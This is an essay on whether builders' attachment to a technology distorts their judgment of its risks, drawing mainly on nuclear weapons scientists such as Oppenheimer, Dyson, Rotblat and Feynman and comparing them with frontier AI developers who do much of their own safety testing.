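# How researchers' attachment to what they build affects their judgment of its risks

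## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People who build a powerful technology usually understand it better than anyone else, so governments and companies ask them how dangerous it is. But building something can also make people attached to it, which may bias their answer. This problem arose early with nuclear weapons, because the scientists who designed the bombs also advised on whether to test them and build bigger ones. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models now face the same problem, because they also do much of the safety testing.

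The physicist Freeman Dyson had such an attachment and eventually acted against it. In 1958 he joined Project Orion, which was designing a spaceship that would carry a large supply of bombs, throw them out behind it and ride on the explosions (Dyson, 1965, *Death of a Project*). He loved the work. In Retro Report's short film *Freeman Dyson*, he recalled being "heart and soul for bombs" and called the feeling of power "intoxicating".

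Dyson also did many of the fallout calculations. In a 1998 interview for the oral-history archive Web of Stories, he said the team had worked out how many people the fallout would kill per kiloton. They judged it an acceptable public health hazard, very small next to coal mining or traffic accidents. That judgment relied partly on cleaner bombs, which never came. "We assumed there would be cleaner bombs to make it acceptable," he said in Times Higher Education's *'We'll make Saturn by '70'*.

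He then spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the US Disarmament Agency, during negotiations for a treaty that would ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and so end Orion. He came to support the treaty because of a graph showing that the number of tests per year had doubled about every three years since 1945. Each test took three years to prepare and raised two new questions, which needed two new tests. He decided that only a ban would stop the growth. In August 1963 he testified for the treaty in the Senate, as The Wire Science recounts.

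So a man who loved Orion and thought its fallout a small danger argued for the treaty that ended it. His reasons were the growth of nuclear testing and the arms race. He doesn't mention any increase in the estimated death toll from Orion.

### The three parts of the claim

The claim that attachment distorts builders' judgment joins three separate claims:

1. Builders identify with the technology. Identification means seeing a technology one has helped to build as part of oneself, so that its success or failure feels like one's own.
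2. Identification shifts their risk estimates. A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It is distinct from a view on whether to accept the harm.
3. Identification shifts their advocacy, meaning their efforts to persuade others to build, use, test, limit or stop the technology.

Identification goes further than enjoying a good problem, since a person can enjoy a puzzle and then forget it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the building of the first atomic bombs, described the appeal of such problems as "technically sweet". Identification can also coexist with reluctance. Physics Today's *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb* notes that Oppenheimer often claimed not to want the title of father of the atomic bomb, but was frequently proud of his part in it.

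Creator bias is a systematic error in judging something, caused by having made it. If builders see less danger than outsiders do, that alone doesn't prove creator bias, because the outsiders may be wrong.

The three parts can vary separately because a recommendation depends on more than risk. Suppose a person supports a project when its benefit exceeds its expected harm, which is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. If a harm of size 100 has a 5% chance, the expected harm is 5, and a neutral person who values the project at 3 would stop it. A builder who also values it at 3 but puts the chance at 2% would go ahead. So would a builder who accepts the 5% figure but values the project at 8 because it is a lifelong dream. Someone who hears only "go ahead" can't tell which builder said it, but the remedies differ. Someone else should redo the first builder's estimate, whereas the second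 builder's estimate is sound and the remedy is to let someone else make the decision.

A builder can also believe the danger is high and keep building. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, left Google in May 2023 and said he regretted his life's work. Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, an excuse that does not depend on a low estimate of the risk.

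### Which way the error would run

Most people who worry about creator bias expect builders to underestimate danger. One AI practitioner interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said, "We trust them because we build them," and added that this trust makes faults harder to see. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) lists several known biases that would have the same effect. One is the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's control over a situation. Studies of financial traders link it to worse performance, and there is some evidence that stress and competition strengthen it, so the review suggests that developers in a race may be especially prone to it. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on findings from other settings. Because the direct evidence is thin, the review proposes studies of AI developers for many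 of the biases it lists.

Identification could also raise researchers' estimates of the risk. Someone who sees a technology as part of themselves may feel that its power is partly their own, and few things are as powerful as a technology that could end the world. Dyson spoke of the seduction of doing something "on a sort of cosmic scale". According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the poetry that Oppenheimer and his fellow bomb-builders borrowed expressed "awful pride". Guilt could have a similar effect, because a person who feels responsible for a technology may dwell on the worst it could do. Oppenheimer wrote after the war, in a passage that Time's *Expiation* quotes, that a "troubled sense of responsibility" was nowhere more acute than among those who had worked on the bomb.

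If low and high risk estimates both count in the claim's favour, nothing counts against it, so anyone testing it has to specify beforehand which direction they expect. One version that could fail is that builders rate their technology as more powerful than outsiders do, and rate their own design as safer than a rival's near-identical one. Pride would produce both results. If builders judge the two designs alike, identification probably has little effect on their estimates, however proud they are.

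### The bomb builders and the AI developers

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed them. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, worked on reactors and plutonium. Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium. In a 2018 lecture on the website of the Atomic Photographers Guild, the speaker complains that the small group of scientists at Los Alamos has overshadowed the "armies of workers and vast factories" at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The same imbalance limits the evidence on identification, because most of the factory workers did not know what they were making and the people who left memoirs were mainly scientists.

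Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic bomb test. PSR Arizona's *What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?* (2023) points out that people at Los Alamos kept working just as hard, although nobody there thought Japan could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. The United States dropped two on Japan that August.

Those were fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times as powerful. During and after the war, scientists called the planned hydrogen bomb "the Super". Edward Teller was its leading advocate. Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build it, and in 1954 the government denied him security clearance.

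The AI counterparts are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to developers of general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper also explains why developers do so much of the testing themselves. They have the model's internals, its training records and any unreleased versions. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Governments do some testing before release, but most of them struggle to hire enough people with the skills. Outsiders may lack the insiders' conflict of interest, but they often cannot see enough of the system to assess the risk.

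American policy has mostly left this arrangement alone. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up one term of the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies as "police yourselves". In December, six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

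### Four other explanations

Suppose a builder sees little danger. Identification is one possible reason, and there are at least four others.

A conflict of interest is a stake, such as pay, shares or career, that gives a person a reason to reach a particular conclusion. A person can have one without feeling any affection for the technology. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. An engineer who privately dislikes the product could still give in to that pressure.

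A selection effect is a difference between builders and others that existed before the builders started work, because people who saw less danger were more likely to join. A laboratory could then be full of optimists even if working there changed no one's mind.

The most charitable explanation is that builders know the technology better and correctly see little danger, while outsiders worry because they understand less. But knowledge can also raise an estimate of risk. Hinton said in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes him describing himself as a scientist who "suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us".

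The fourth explanation is the workplace. Secrecy and division of labour can leave people knowing only a small part of the work, with only their colleagues to discuss it with. A physicist who joined Orion recalls, in Inference's *Reflections on Project Orion*, that Dyson would not describe the spaceship over the telephone but could outline it in person because the physicist still held a clearance for nuclear secrets. The public first learned the facts from Dyson's article in 1965, when the project was over. Close-knit teams have a related problem, groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together.

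These explanations predict different things about when a builder's view of the danger should change.

| Explanation | After joining | After a technical success | After leaving | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Shifts as the person's own contribution grows | Shifts further, even if the success carries no news about safety | Persists, because the work still feels like one's own | Own design against a rival's similar one |
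| Conflict of interest | Shifts once pay or career depends on the project | Shifts if the stake grows | Fades when the stake ends | Private views against public ones |
| Selection effect | Little change | Little change | Little change | Recruits against people who declined to join |
| Better knowledge | Moves with what the person learns, up or down | Moves only if the success carries news about safety | Stays until new evidence arrives | Outsiders who receive the same information |
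| Secrecy and division of labour | Narrows to the person's own task | May change if success lifts the secrecy | Changes once the person sees the whole | Staff with wide access against staff with narrow access |

Real cases don't fit the table neatly. Someone who leaves a company may keep the shares, people who leave are often the ones who were already worried, and several explanations can apply to one person at once. The timing of a change in view can still help separate them. Hinton described his shorter timeline while he still worked at Google, which fits new knowledge better than release from a conflict of interest. But he said he left so that he could speak freely, so his job does seem to have held back his advocacy. Dyson's case is harder to classify. The testing curve was new information, but he considered the ban in a new workplace, and he said in 1998 that of course he was for it,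 because "that was what the Disarmament Agency was about".

### What each kind of evidence can show

Memoirs are the best source on identification, since only the builder knows how the work felt. They are much weaker on why someone changed their mind. Dyson, for example, gave two conflicting accounts, both decades later. In one, he plotted the curve of bomb tests himself while making up his mind over two summers at the agency. In the other, he glanced at a sheet that other people had plotted and was "converted in one moment" like St Paul. Davies and Roy-Stang describe laboratory research in which people who had a list of their earlier reasoning in front of them showed much less hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past outcome as more predictable than it was. For the same reason, a memo from 1950 is better evidence than a recollection from 1990. For weapons tests, archives also let historians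 compare scientists' written predictions with the results. But archives provide no control group of equally expert physicists who never worked on bombs, and a prediction may be wrong simply because the physics was hard.

Experiments can provide a control group by randomly assigning who builds an object and who merely receives it. This rules out selection and holds pay and knowledge roughly equal. The best-known result is the IKEA effect, the tendency to value an object more because one assembled it oneself. However, assembling a flat-pack box for an hour is a poor substitute for working on a weapon for ten years, and the price people put on the box doesn't measure how dangerous they think it is.

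Comparisons of developers with outsiders deal with real technologies and real risks. They can show whether the two groups judge those risks differently and which group judges them to be greater. The direction is not obvious, since the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough" describes a technology's makers as less sure of it than its committed users are. These comparisons cannot easily explain the difference, however. People are not randomly assigned to careers, so selection, knowledge and money all remain possible causes unless the researcher also has a record of the developers' views from before they became developers.

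The statements, surveys and decisions of AI developers are the most direct evidence on the present problem, but also the hardest to interpret. A chief executive speaks to investors and regulators as well as to the public. Survey respondents choose whether to answer. The worst harms that people forecast have not happened, so nobody can yet check those forecasts against the outcome, the way historians can check a predicted bomb yield. Smaller questions already have answers. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. The developers had missed these problems or left them in place, but the reason could have been attachment, haste or oversight.

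## What bomb scientists said about their attachment to the work

Many of the scientists who built nuclear weapons later described a strong pull towards the work. Several said it had kept them from asking whether to go on, but hardly any said it had made the bomb seem less dangerous. Most people who worry about creator bias have the second effect in mind, but the scientists' own accounts support the first much better.

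### Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" testimony

Oppenheimer made the best-known statement about the pull of the work, and people usually quote it without its context. He made it in April 1954, at a hearing on his security clearance before a board of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. He was accused, among other things, of delaying the hydrogen bomb. On 13 April he explained why the committee he chaired had advised in October 1949 against a crash programme to build it. He said the committee had objected because it disliked the weapon, not because it thought the weapon impossible to build (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

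The 1949 design for the hydrogen bomb was poor, and by 1951 Teller and others had found a much better one. Oppenheimer said he found it hard to imagine that the committee would have written in the same tone if it had known in late 1949 what it knew by early 1951. He explained this with a line that Geoffrey Hinton later borrowed, that people who see something "technically sweet" simply go ahead with it. He said that people argue about what to do with the thing only after the technical success, and that this had happened with the atomic bomb.

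Gordon Gray, who chaired the board, returned to the subject on 16 April and asked whether Oppenheimer's concern about the use of the hydrogen bomb had grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer said that was "the opposite of true". Leaving aside its use, he said his feeling about *developing* the bomb had changed once he saw how to do it. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing", so weak technically that one could also argue against wanting the bomb at all. The 1951 programme, he said, was so sweet "that you could not argue about that". That left the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb once the country had it.

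The new design changed what Oppenheimer advocated, but he never suggested that it made the hydrogen bomb less dangerous. A bomb that works is more dangerous than one that might not.

It is less clear that the sweetness changed Oppenheimer's recommendation, because he also gave a strategic reason. He said that if the committee had had the technical insight he had by 1954, it would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going ahead at full steam. If a good design existed, Soviet physicists could find it too. That reason would mean better knowledge changed his recommendation. The same breakthrough made the design attractive and made a Soviet bomb look harder to prevent, so we can't tell from his testimony how much each counted. He also had a motive for stressing the sweetness, since he was answering a charge of obstruction and it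 helped him to say that he dropped his objections once the physics was good.

The "sweet" design was also not mainly Oppenheimer's. He named Teller as the principal inventor and claimed for himself one idea that was "not very ingenious" but turned out to be useful. His famous line therefore describes the attraction of a good solution, whoever found it, which is weaker than identifying with the work. He came closer to that on 5 May, when he treated his part in making the bomb as a reason to keep worrying about it. He told the board that, "having played an active part in promoting a revolution in warfare", he felt he had to be as responsible as he could about what came of it.

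### Why they went on after Germany's defeat

Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Forty years later, in *Rotblat Account*, he asked why his colleagues had not left too and listed the reasons they had given him.

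Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, wrote that the reason other scientists most often gave for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations and predictions were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait until peace came, because the bomb might end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat described all of these people as a minority with a social conscience. He wrote that the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

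The career worry is a conflict of interest, and the hope of saving American lives is a judgment about benefits. Curiosity is a kind of attachment to the question and its answer, so it should fade once the answer is known, whereas identification should last. None of the listed reasons is a belief that the bomb was safe.

Rotblat drew his list from conversations rather than a survey, and it has no numbers. Some of the conversations took place before he announced his decision and others much later. In between, the security officers forbade him to discuss the matter. The list has some support from the time. Late in 1944 Captain Parsons, a naval officer who served as an associate director at Los Alamos, complained in a memorandum that some civilian scientists cared more about experiments than about weaponry. Their curiosity annoyed him, so he had no reason to invent it. *Bombs and Poetry* (Dyson,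 1982) quotes the covering letter, in which Oppenheimer agreed with Parsons about "the fallacy of regarding a controlled test as the culmination" of the laboratory's work.

Robert Wilson, who headed the research division, had been a pacifist before the war. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany fell, and that he could not understand why he hadn't. He said the idea of leaving "simply was not in the air", and that it was as though they had been programmed and were acting as automatons. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, recalled in the same film that nobody slowed down after the German surrender. He thought this had little to do with Japan. He said "the machinery had caught us in its trap" and they were anxious to get the bomb to work.

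Wilson did once stop to think, though. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble with the security officers, then came and dominated the discussion. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson said the winning argument was that the scientists should go back to the laboratory and build the bomb, so that it could be demonstrated before delegates met in San Francisco to found the United Nations. Otherwise the military might keep it secret, and the delegates would design the peace without knowing about it.

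This is a serious argument, and it assumes that the bomb is very dangerous. But the conference ran from 25 April until June, and the first test took place on 16 July. The deadline had passed by then, and nobody had stopped working. Wilson himself called the argument a "rationalization".

Richard Feynman joined the Manhattan Project as a graduate student. In his talk *Los Alamos From Below*, he said that he first refused to join, went back to his thesis for about three minutes, and then thought about Hitler having the bomb. By four o'clock he was at a desk calculating. In an account reproduced by Quotewise, he said that he and his colleagues had started for a good reason, then the hard work became a pleasure and an excitement, and "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop". In a 1981 television interview, he judged it immoral that he had stopped thinking. When Germany was defeated, it had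 not occurred to him that his reason for building the bomb was gone.

These accounts agree with what Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, said much closer to the events. He testified at the 1954 hearing that only when the bomb fell on Japan "did we start thinking about the moral implications". The men describe a failure to reconsider. Feynman did not look at the danger again, so he never judged whether it had become smaller.

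Some explanations for this don't involve attachment. Dyson attributed it to obedience, pointing to Oppenheimer's assurance to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, that the laboratory was "operating under a directive to produce weapons". He concluded that Oppenheimer had subordinated his own and his colleagues' judgment to military authority. Secrecy mattered too. Wilson said in the film that he did not know of a single person who had left. Yet according to Brown's (2025) biography of Rotblat, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Rotblat had worked in Wilson's own cyclotron group. Wilson may well have known that Rotblat had gone, but the official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. Security officers had hidden the real reason, and with it the one example that might have led others to think of leaving.

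### Glitter, pride and beautiful physics

In his memoir, *A Reluctant Division Leader*, Wilson wrote of the time after the July test, "For me, the project was over." He gave up his clearance at the end of the war.

Dyson described an attraction to nuclear weapons that continues after a successful test. He spent the last two years of the war with the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command and came to nuclear explosives later, through Project Orion. In the second part of *The Day after Trinity*, he said he had felt the "glitter of nuclear weapons" himself and that it was "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". He talked of holding the energy that fuels the stars, making it do your bidding, and lifting a million tons of rock into the sky. He said it gives people "an illusion of illimitable power".

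Dyson's speech about the glitter of nuclear weapons is about as near to identification with the bomb as the testimony gets, because he describes its power as coming to feel like the scientist's own. He was also warning about this feeling, which he called an illusion and blamed, in some ways, for "all our troubles". If the glitter ever led him to underestimate a danger, the most likely example is his assumption that cleaner bombs would arrive in time for Orion. He made that assumption while he was still in love with the project, long before he gave the speech.

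Scientists could be proud of the bomb and still think it very dangerous. After the war Dyson worked at Cornell University with Bethe, Wilson and Philip Morrison, who had carried the core of the Nagasaki bomb to the Pacific island of Tinian. In the Nuclear Museum's *Freeman Dyson's Interview* (2008), he said that all three were quite proud of what they had done but were convinced that the evils that could come of it were much greater than whatever good it had achieved. They campaigned for international control of the weapons.

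Theodore Taylor, who led Orion, had earlier designed fission bombs at Los Alamos, including some of the smallest and the most powerful that the United States had tested. John McPhee's *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974), a portrait of Taylor, describes a man who delighted in the ingenuity of the designs and who, at one test in Nevada, used a curved mirror to light a cigarette from the fireball. By the time McPhee met him, Taylor was warning that a few people with stolen nuclear material could build a bomb. He was plainly attached to the work, but his estimate of its risks rose, most likely because years of making bombs smaller had taught him how little it takes to make one.

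Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that the physics of thermonuclear explosions was a paradise for a theorist. He denied that this was his main motive, because he could have found other problems to absorb him. He said he was driven most by the conviction that the work was essential to balance American power, and he thought of himself as a kind of soldier. His remark about the physics shows attachment to the work, but nothing else in this account shows attachment or a changed view of the danger. A sceptic could doubt his denial because people seldom know their own motives, but the same doubt would apply equally to Feynman's confession.

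Some Los Alamos veterans rejected the idea that scientists had a special tie to the bomb. Dyson recalls that many of them were furious when Oppenheimer said after the war that physicists had "known sin". They believed they had done honest technical work to win a war and were no guiltier than anyone else who made weapons. Dyson still thought Oppenheimer had a point, because soldiers suffered in the war while the scientists at Los Alamos were having the best time of their lives.

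### When their view of the danger changed

When the scientists report that their estimate of the risk changed, it usually rose, and usually because of new information. As the fear of a German bomb faded, many of them began to fear a nuclear arms race after the war, according to the CERN Courier. Rotblat got that fear from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Rotblat had another shock in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

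Being a creator seems to have added to Rotblat's worry. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he told the historian Martin Sherwin that he had proposed work on a bomb in Liverpool in 1939 without knowing that anyone else in Britain was thinking about it. Because he had started the work himself, he felt more responsible than colleagues whom others had recruited. This identification, or something close to it, was part of why he left the project.

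Feynman's talk includes a more practical case. The plant at Oak Ridge was separating the explosive form of uranium, and the Army had told the people there almost nothing about how a bomb worked. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and saw workers wheeling about a large tank of uranium solution. They planned to handle the purified material the same way. They underestimated the danger because they did not know that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons are far more effective, so a dangerous reaction needs less than a tenth as much uranium. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to insist that the engineers learn the physics. After one meeting they understood the risk, and they redesigned the plant.

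Wilson's memoir describes the episode that looks most like builders underrating a danger. A group in another division was stacking blocks of enriched uranium to find the point at which a chain reaction would sustain itself. The group had decided against elaborate safety devices like those on cyclotrons and chose "to depend on their wits alone". Wilson objected but let the matter drop, because they were some of the best physicists on the project and it was not his division. A few months later, one of them came to use the cyclotron and began stacking blocks on a wooden table while Wilson watched. The neutron counter stayed silent, which the physicist said was normal. Wilson checked and found that the counter was not working because its high voltage was off. When they switched it on, it started "blazing away", and a few more blocks could have killed them both.

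Here, as the claim predicts, the people who had designed the procedure trusted it, and an equally expert colleague from the next division did not. But this is one incident, and haste or bravado would explain it just as well. Wilson's own response is at least as telling, because he judged the risk correctly and the pressure of the work still kept him from following through. He complained all the way up to Oppenheimer, but went back to the desert the next day to prepare the test. He wrote that he might have saved two people's lives if he had stayed to pursue the matter.

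### What observers found in the laboratories

Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984 and then spent a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control. Her paper *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) collects recurring images of birth from the history of the bomb. People at Los Alamos called it Oppenheimer's baby. Officials cabled the Secretary of War about the first test as if announcing the birth of a healthy boy, and Teller announced the first hydrogen explosion by saying "It's a boy."

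The images fit the idea that makers saw the bomb as their offspring, but they are weak evidence for it, because a secret message has to look innocent and a birth announcement is an obvious choice. Cohn's report on herself is more interesting. Although she had built no weapons, she learned the experts' language of "clean bombs" and "collateral damage", found it fun to speak, and noticed that the more she used it, the less nuclear war frightened her. If a year of such talk can reduce a critic's fear, some of the calm of weapons designers may come from the people around them, and a researcher who compared designers with the general public would wrongly attribute it to having built the weapons.

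Cohn met mostly strategists, but the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied weapons designers, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California in the late 1980s. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he argued that underground tests affected them like a ritual. A designer predicted what a device would do, waited through long preparations that could go wrong in many ways, and then saw the prediction come true. Each success gave designers a sense of mastery over something terrifying and strengthened their faith that the weapons would keep the peace.

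If Gusterson is right, this is the best evidence in the section that the work shifted scientists' estimates of risk. A successful test shows that a bomb explodes as planned, but it gives almost no evidence about whether deterrence will hold in a crisis, so it should not raise confidence in deterrence. But Gusterson relied on interviews and observation, and did not measure anyone's confidence before and after a test. The confidence he found may also partly reflect who joined and stayed, since Livermore recruited people who were willing to work on weapons, and those who came to doubt deterrence could leave.

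Dyson knew some of the later designers and admired them. He said in the 2008 Nuclear Museum interview that they believed what they had been doing made sense, and added, "you have got to believe that". He had tried arguing with them, without much success. He conceded that they knew the subject in a way he never would, so they may have been right.

### Late memories and missing ones

Most of this testimony was given decades after the events, and it contains errors that anyone can check. Wilson remembered between 30 and 50 people at his meeting when he spoke in the film, but about 20 in the 1982 Nuclear Museum interview. Dyson told his audience that Rotblat left Los Alamos on 9 May 1945, the day the war in Europe ended, but Rotblat had left more than four months earlier.

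Rotblat's own account is also open to question. He told Sherwin that he heard in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin doubted the date because the direct evidence came later, but Rotblat stood by it. A writer in The New York Review of Books, who had talked to Rotblat, instead connects the decision with evidence that an American intelligence mission gathered in Strasbourg late that year. Brown calls the departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's "moralistic account", though "no less noble". James Chadwick, who led the British team, saw clear advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Rotblat did worry about his wife, so the cover story was partly true. He had not wanted to write about any of it until an editor pressed him.

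Witnesses also disagree about how the scientists felt. Feynman remembered celebrating after the first test, playing drums on a jeep, while Wilson sat moping and called the bomb a terrible thing. But Wilson wrote that he had "exulted" with his colleagues when it went off. He may have felt both at different times, but someone who read only one of these accounts would get the wrong idea of him.

Letters from the time don't depend on later memory, but they have other problems. In October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, a fellow member of his committee, that the Super had "long been dear to Teller's heart". Oppenheimer opposed the project and was preparing for a meeting about it. Teller explained himself differently. Looking back on Los Alamos for the Academy of Achievement, he credited the work with giving America, and not the Soviets, the first say in the atomic age. He expressed neither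 attachment nor a changed estimate of the danger in that passage. People in these disputes tended to attribute their own position to strategy and their opponents' to attachment.

The largest gap in the evidence comes from the people who wrote nothing. If Rotblat was right that most of his colleagues had no scruples, most of them also had little to confess, and the surviving accounts overstate how common both the fascination and the remorse were. Feynman's talk describes one such group. The Army had sent young men with engineering ability to Los Alamos to run calculating machines, without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over and got permission to explain the bomb to them, they finished nine in three months, working nights and inventing better methods. A new boss may account for some of the improvement, but the men seem to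 have become attached to the work within days of learning what it was. Nobody recorded what they thought of its dangers.

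## How weapons designers estimated the dangers of their tests

Attachment could have led weapons scientists to underestimate the harm from their tests, or made them proud of the bomb's power and so led them to overestimate the size of the explosions. In three famous cases, their errors ran in different directions. Physicists overstated the danger of igniting the atmosphere. In the 1954 hydrogen bomb tests, designers underestimated the size of the explosions more often than they overestimated it. In both 1945 and 1954, fallout reached people whom forecasters had expected to be safe.

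### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might be built. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller came in one day and asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy that heated more nitrogen. If the air gained heat this way faster than it lost it, the reaction would spread around the world.

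Oppenheimer called ignition "a terrible possibility" and took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who headed the Met Lab. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found it "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller was soon convinced.

Air doesn't burn like this for two reasons. Each nitrogen nucleus carries seven positive charges, so nuclei repel each other strongly and seldom get close enough to fuse unless they are moving extremely fast. The electrons in hot air also give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the surrounding air is transparent to them.

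Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set this out in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, known as LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the method. For each temperature, the report compares two rates:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The safety factor is the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, so a reaction dies out when the factor is above 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report based its estimate on the size of the nuclei, as if any two that touched would react. Each fusion could release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, but it always stayed above 1.

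The report concluded that a chain reaction in the air was unlikely. On its last page, however, it acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to take the missing measurements. For security reasons, nobody told the physicists who used it exactly why the results mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the report had overstated the danger.

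Those measurements are much better evidence than the planet's survival, because one harmless test would have been almost equally likely whether the chance of disaster was zero or a few in a million. But the measurements came years after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945 in New Mexico. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that more experiments were needed. The test went ahead without them, and the physicists relied on theory, which turned out to be right.

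The best-known number from this episode is "three in a million", and some people now want AI companies to calculate a similar figure. It comes from a 1959 magazine interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. In this version, three in a million is the highest risk he would accept, and the estimate itself is lower but unstated. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited three in a million as the estimate itself.

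Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. LA-602 supports him on one point, since a safety factor is a ratio of two rates and can't be read as a probability. But Bethe seems to have grown more certain. He later said that in 1942 he had found ignition very unlikely, and LA-602 still did not completely rule it out in 1946.

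Teller raised the danger although he was keener on fusion than anyone else in the group, which counts against the idea that enthusiasts overlook the risks of what they love. Bethe said that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that would fuel a hydrogen bomb. The belief that fusion was easy to start gave Teller reason both to expect a hydrogen bomb to work and to worry that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air.

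Teller was more reassuring when he was promoting the Super. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of its igniting the atmosphere. Less than ten months later he co-authored LA-602, which called for further work. This contrast is the part of the episode that looks most like creator bias, but it shows only a difference in how sure he sounded. His private estimate may have been the same both times.

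Outsiders were no better at estimating the dangers. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He told Bethe that the case for taking even the slightest risk looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He was wrong about the sea, and in this case the weapons designers knew more than he did.

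### Fallout from the first atomic test

The builders knew much less about fallout, the radioactive dust that falls after a nuclear explosion. About three weeks before the Trinity test, Oppenheimer wrote that even on "the most extreme assumptions" no community would receive a serious dose of radiation. He also thought that nobody outside the area the project controlled would be "measurably exposed". *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history from Los Alamos, quotes the letter and describes what happened next.

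Oppenheimer had some evidence from a test in May, when the laboratory blew up 100 tons of TNT threaded with radioactive material from Hanford. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98% of the material went up into the sky, and he later thought it very unlikely that any of it had come down. But Trinity was more than two hundred times as powerful, and its fireball sucked up hundreds of tons of earth.

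The laboratory did not rely on its director's forecast. It had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to evacuate people, and a false press release that would blame the evacuation on exploding gas shells. Two days before the test, the project's doctors set a radiation exposure limit of 75 roentgens (R, the unit used at the time) over two weeks. They also raised the threshold for evacuation to 15 R an hour. Carr notes that the US Department of Energy now limits its workers to about 5 R a year.

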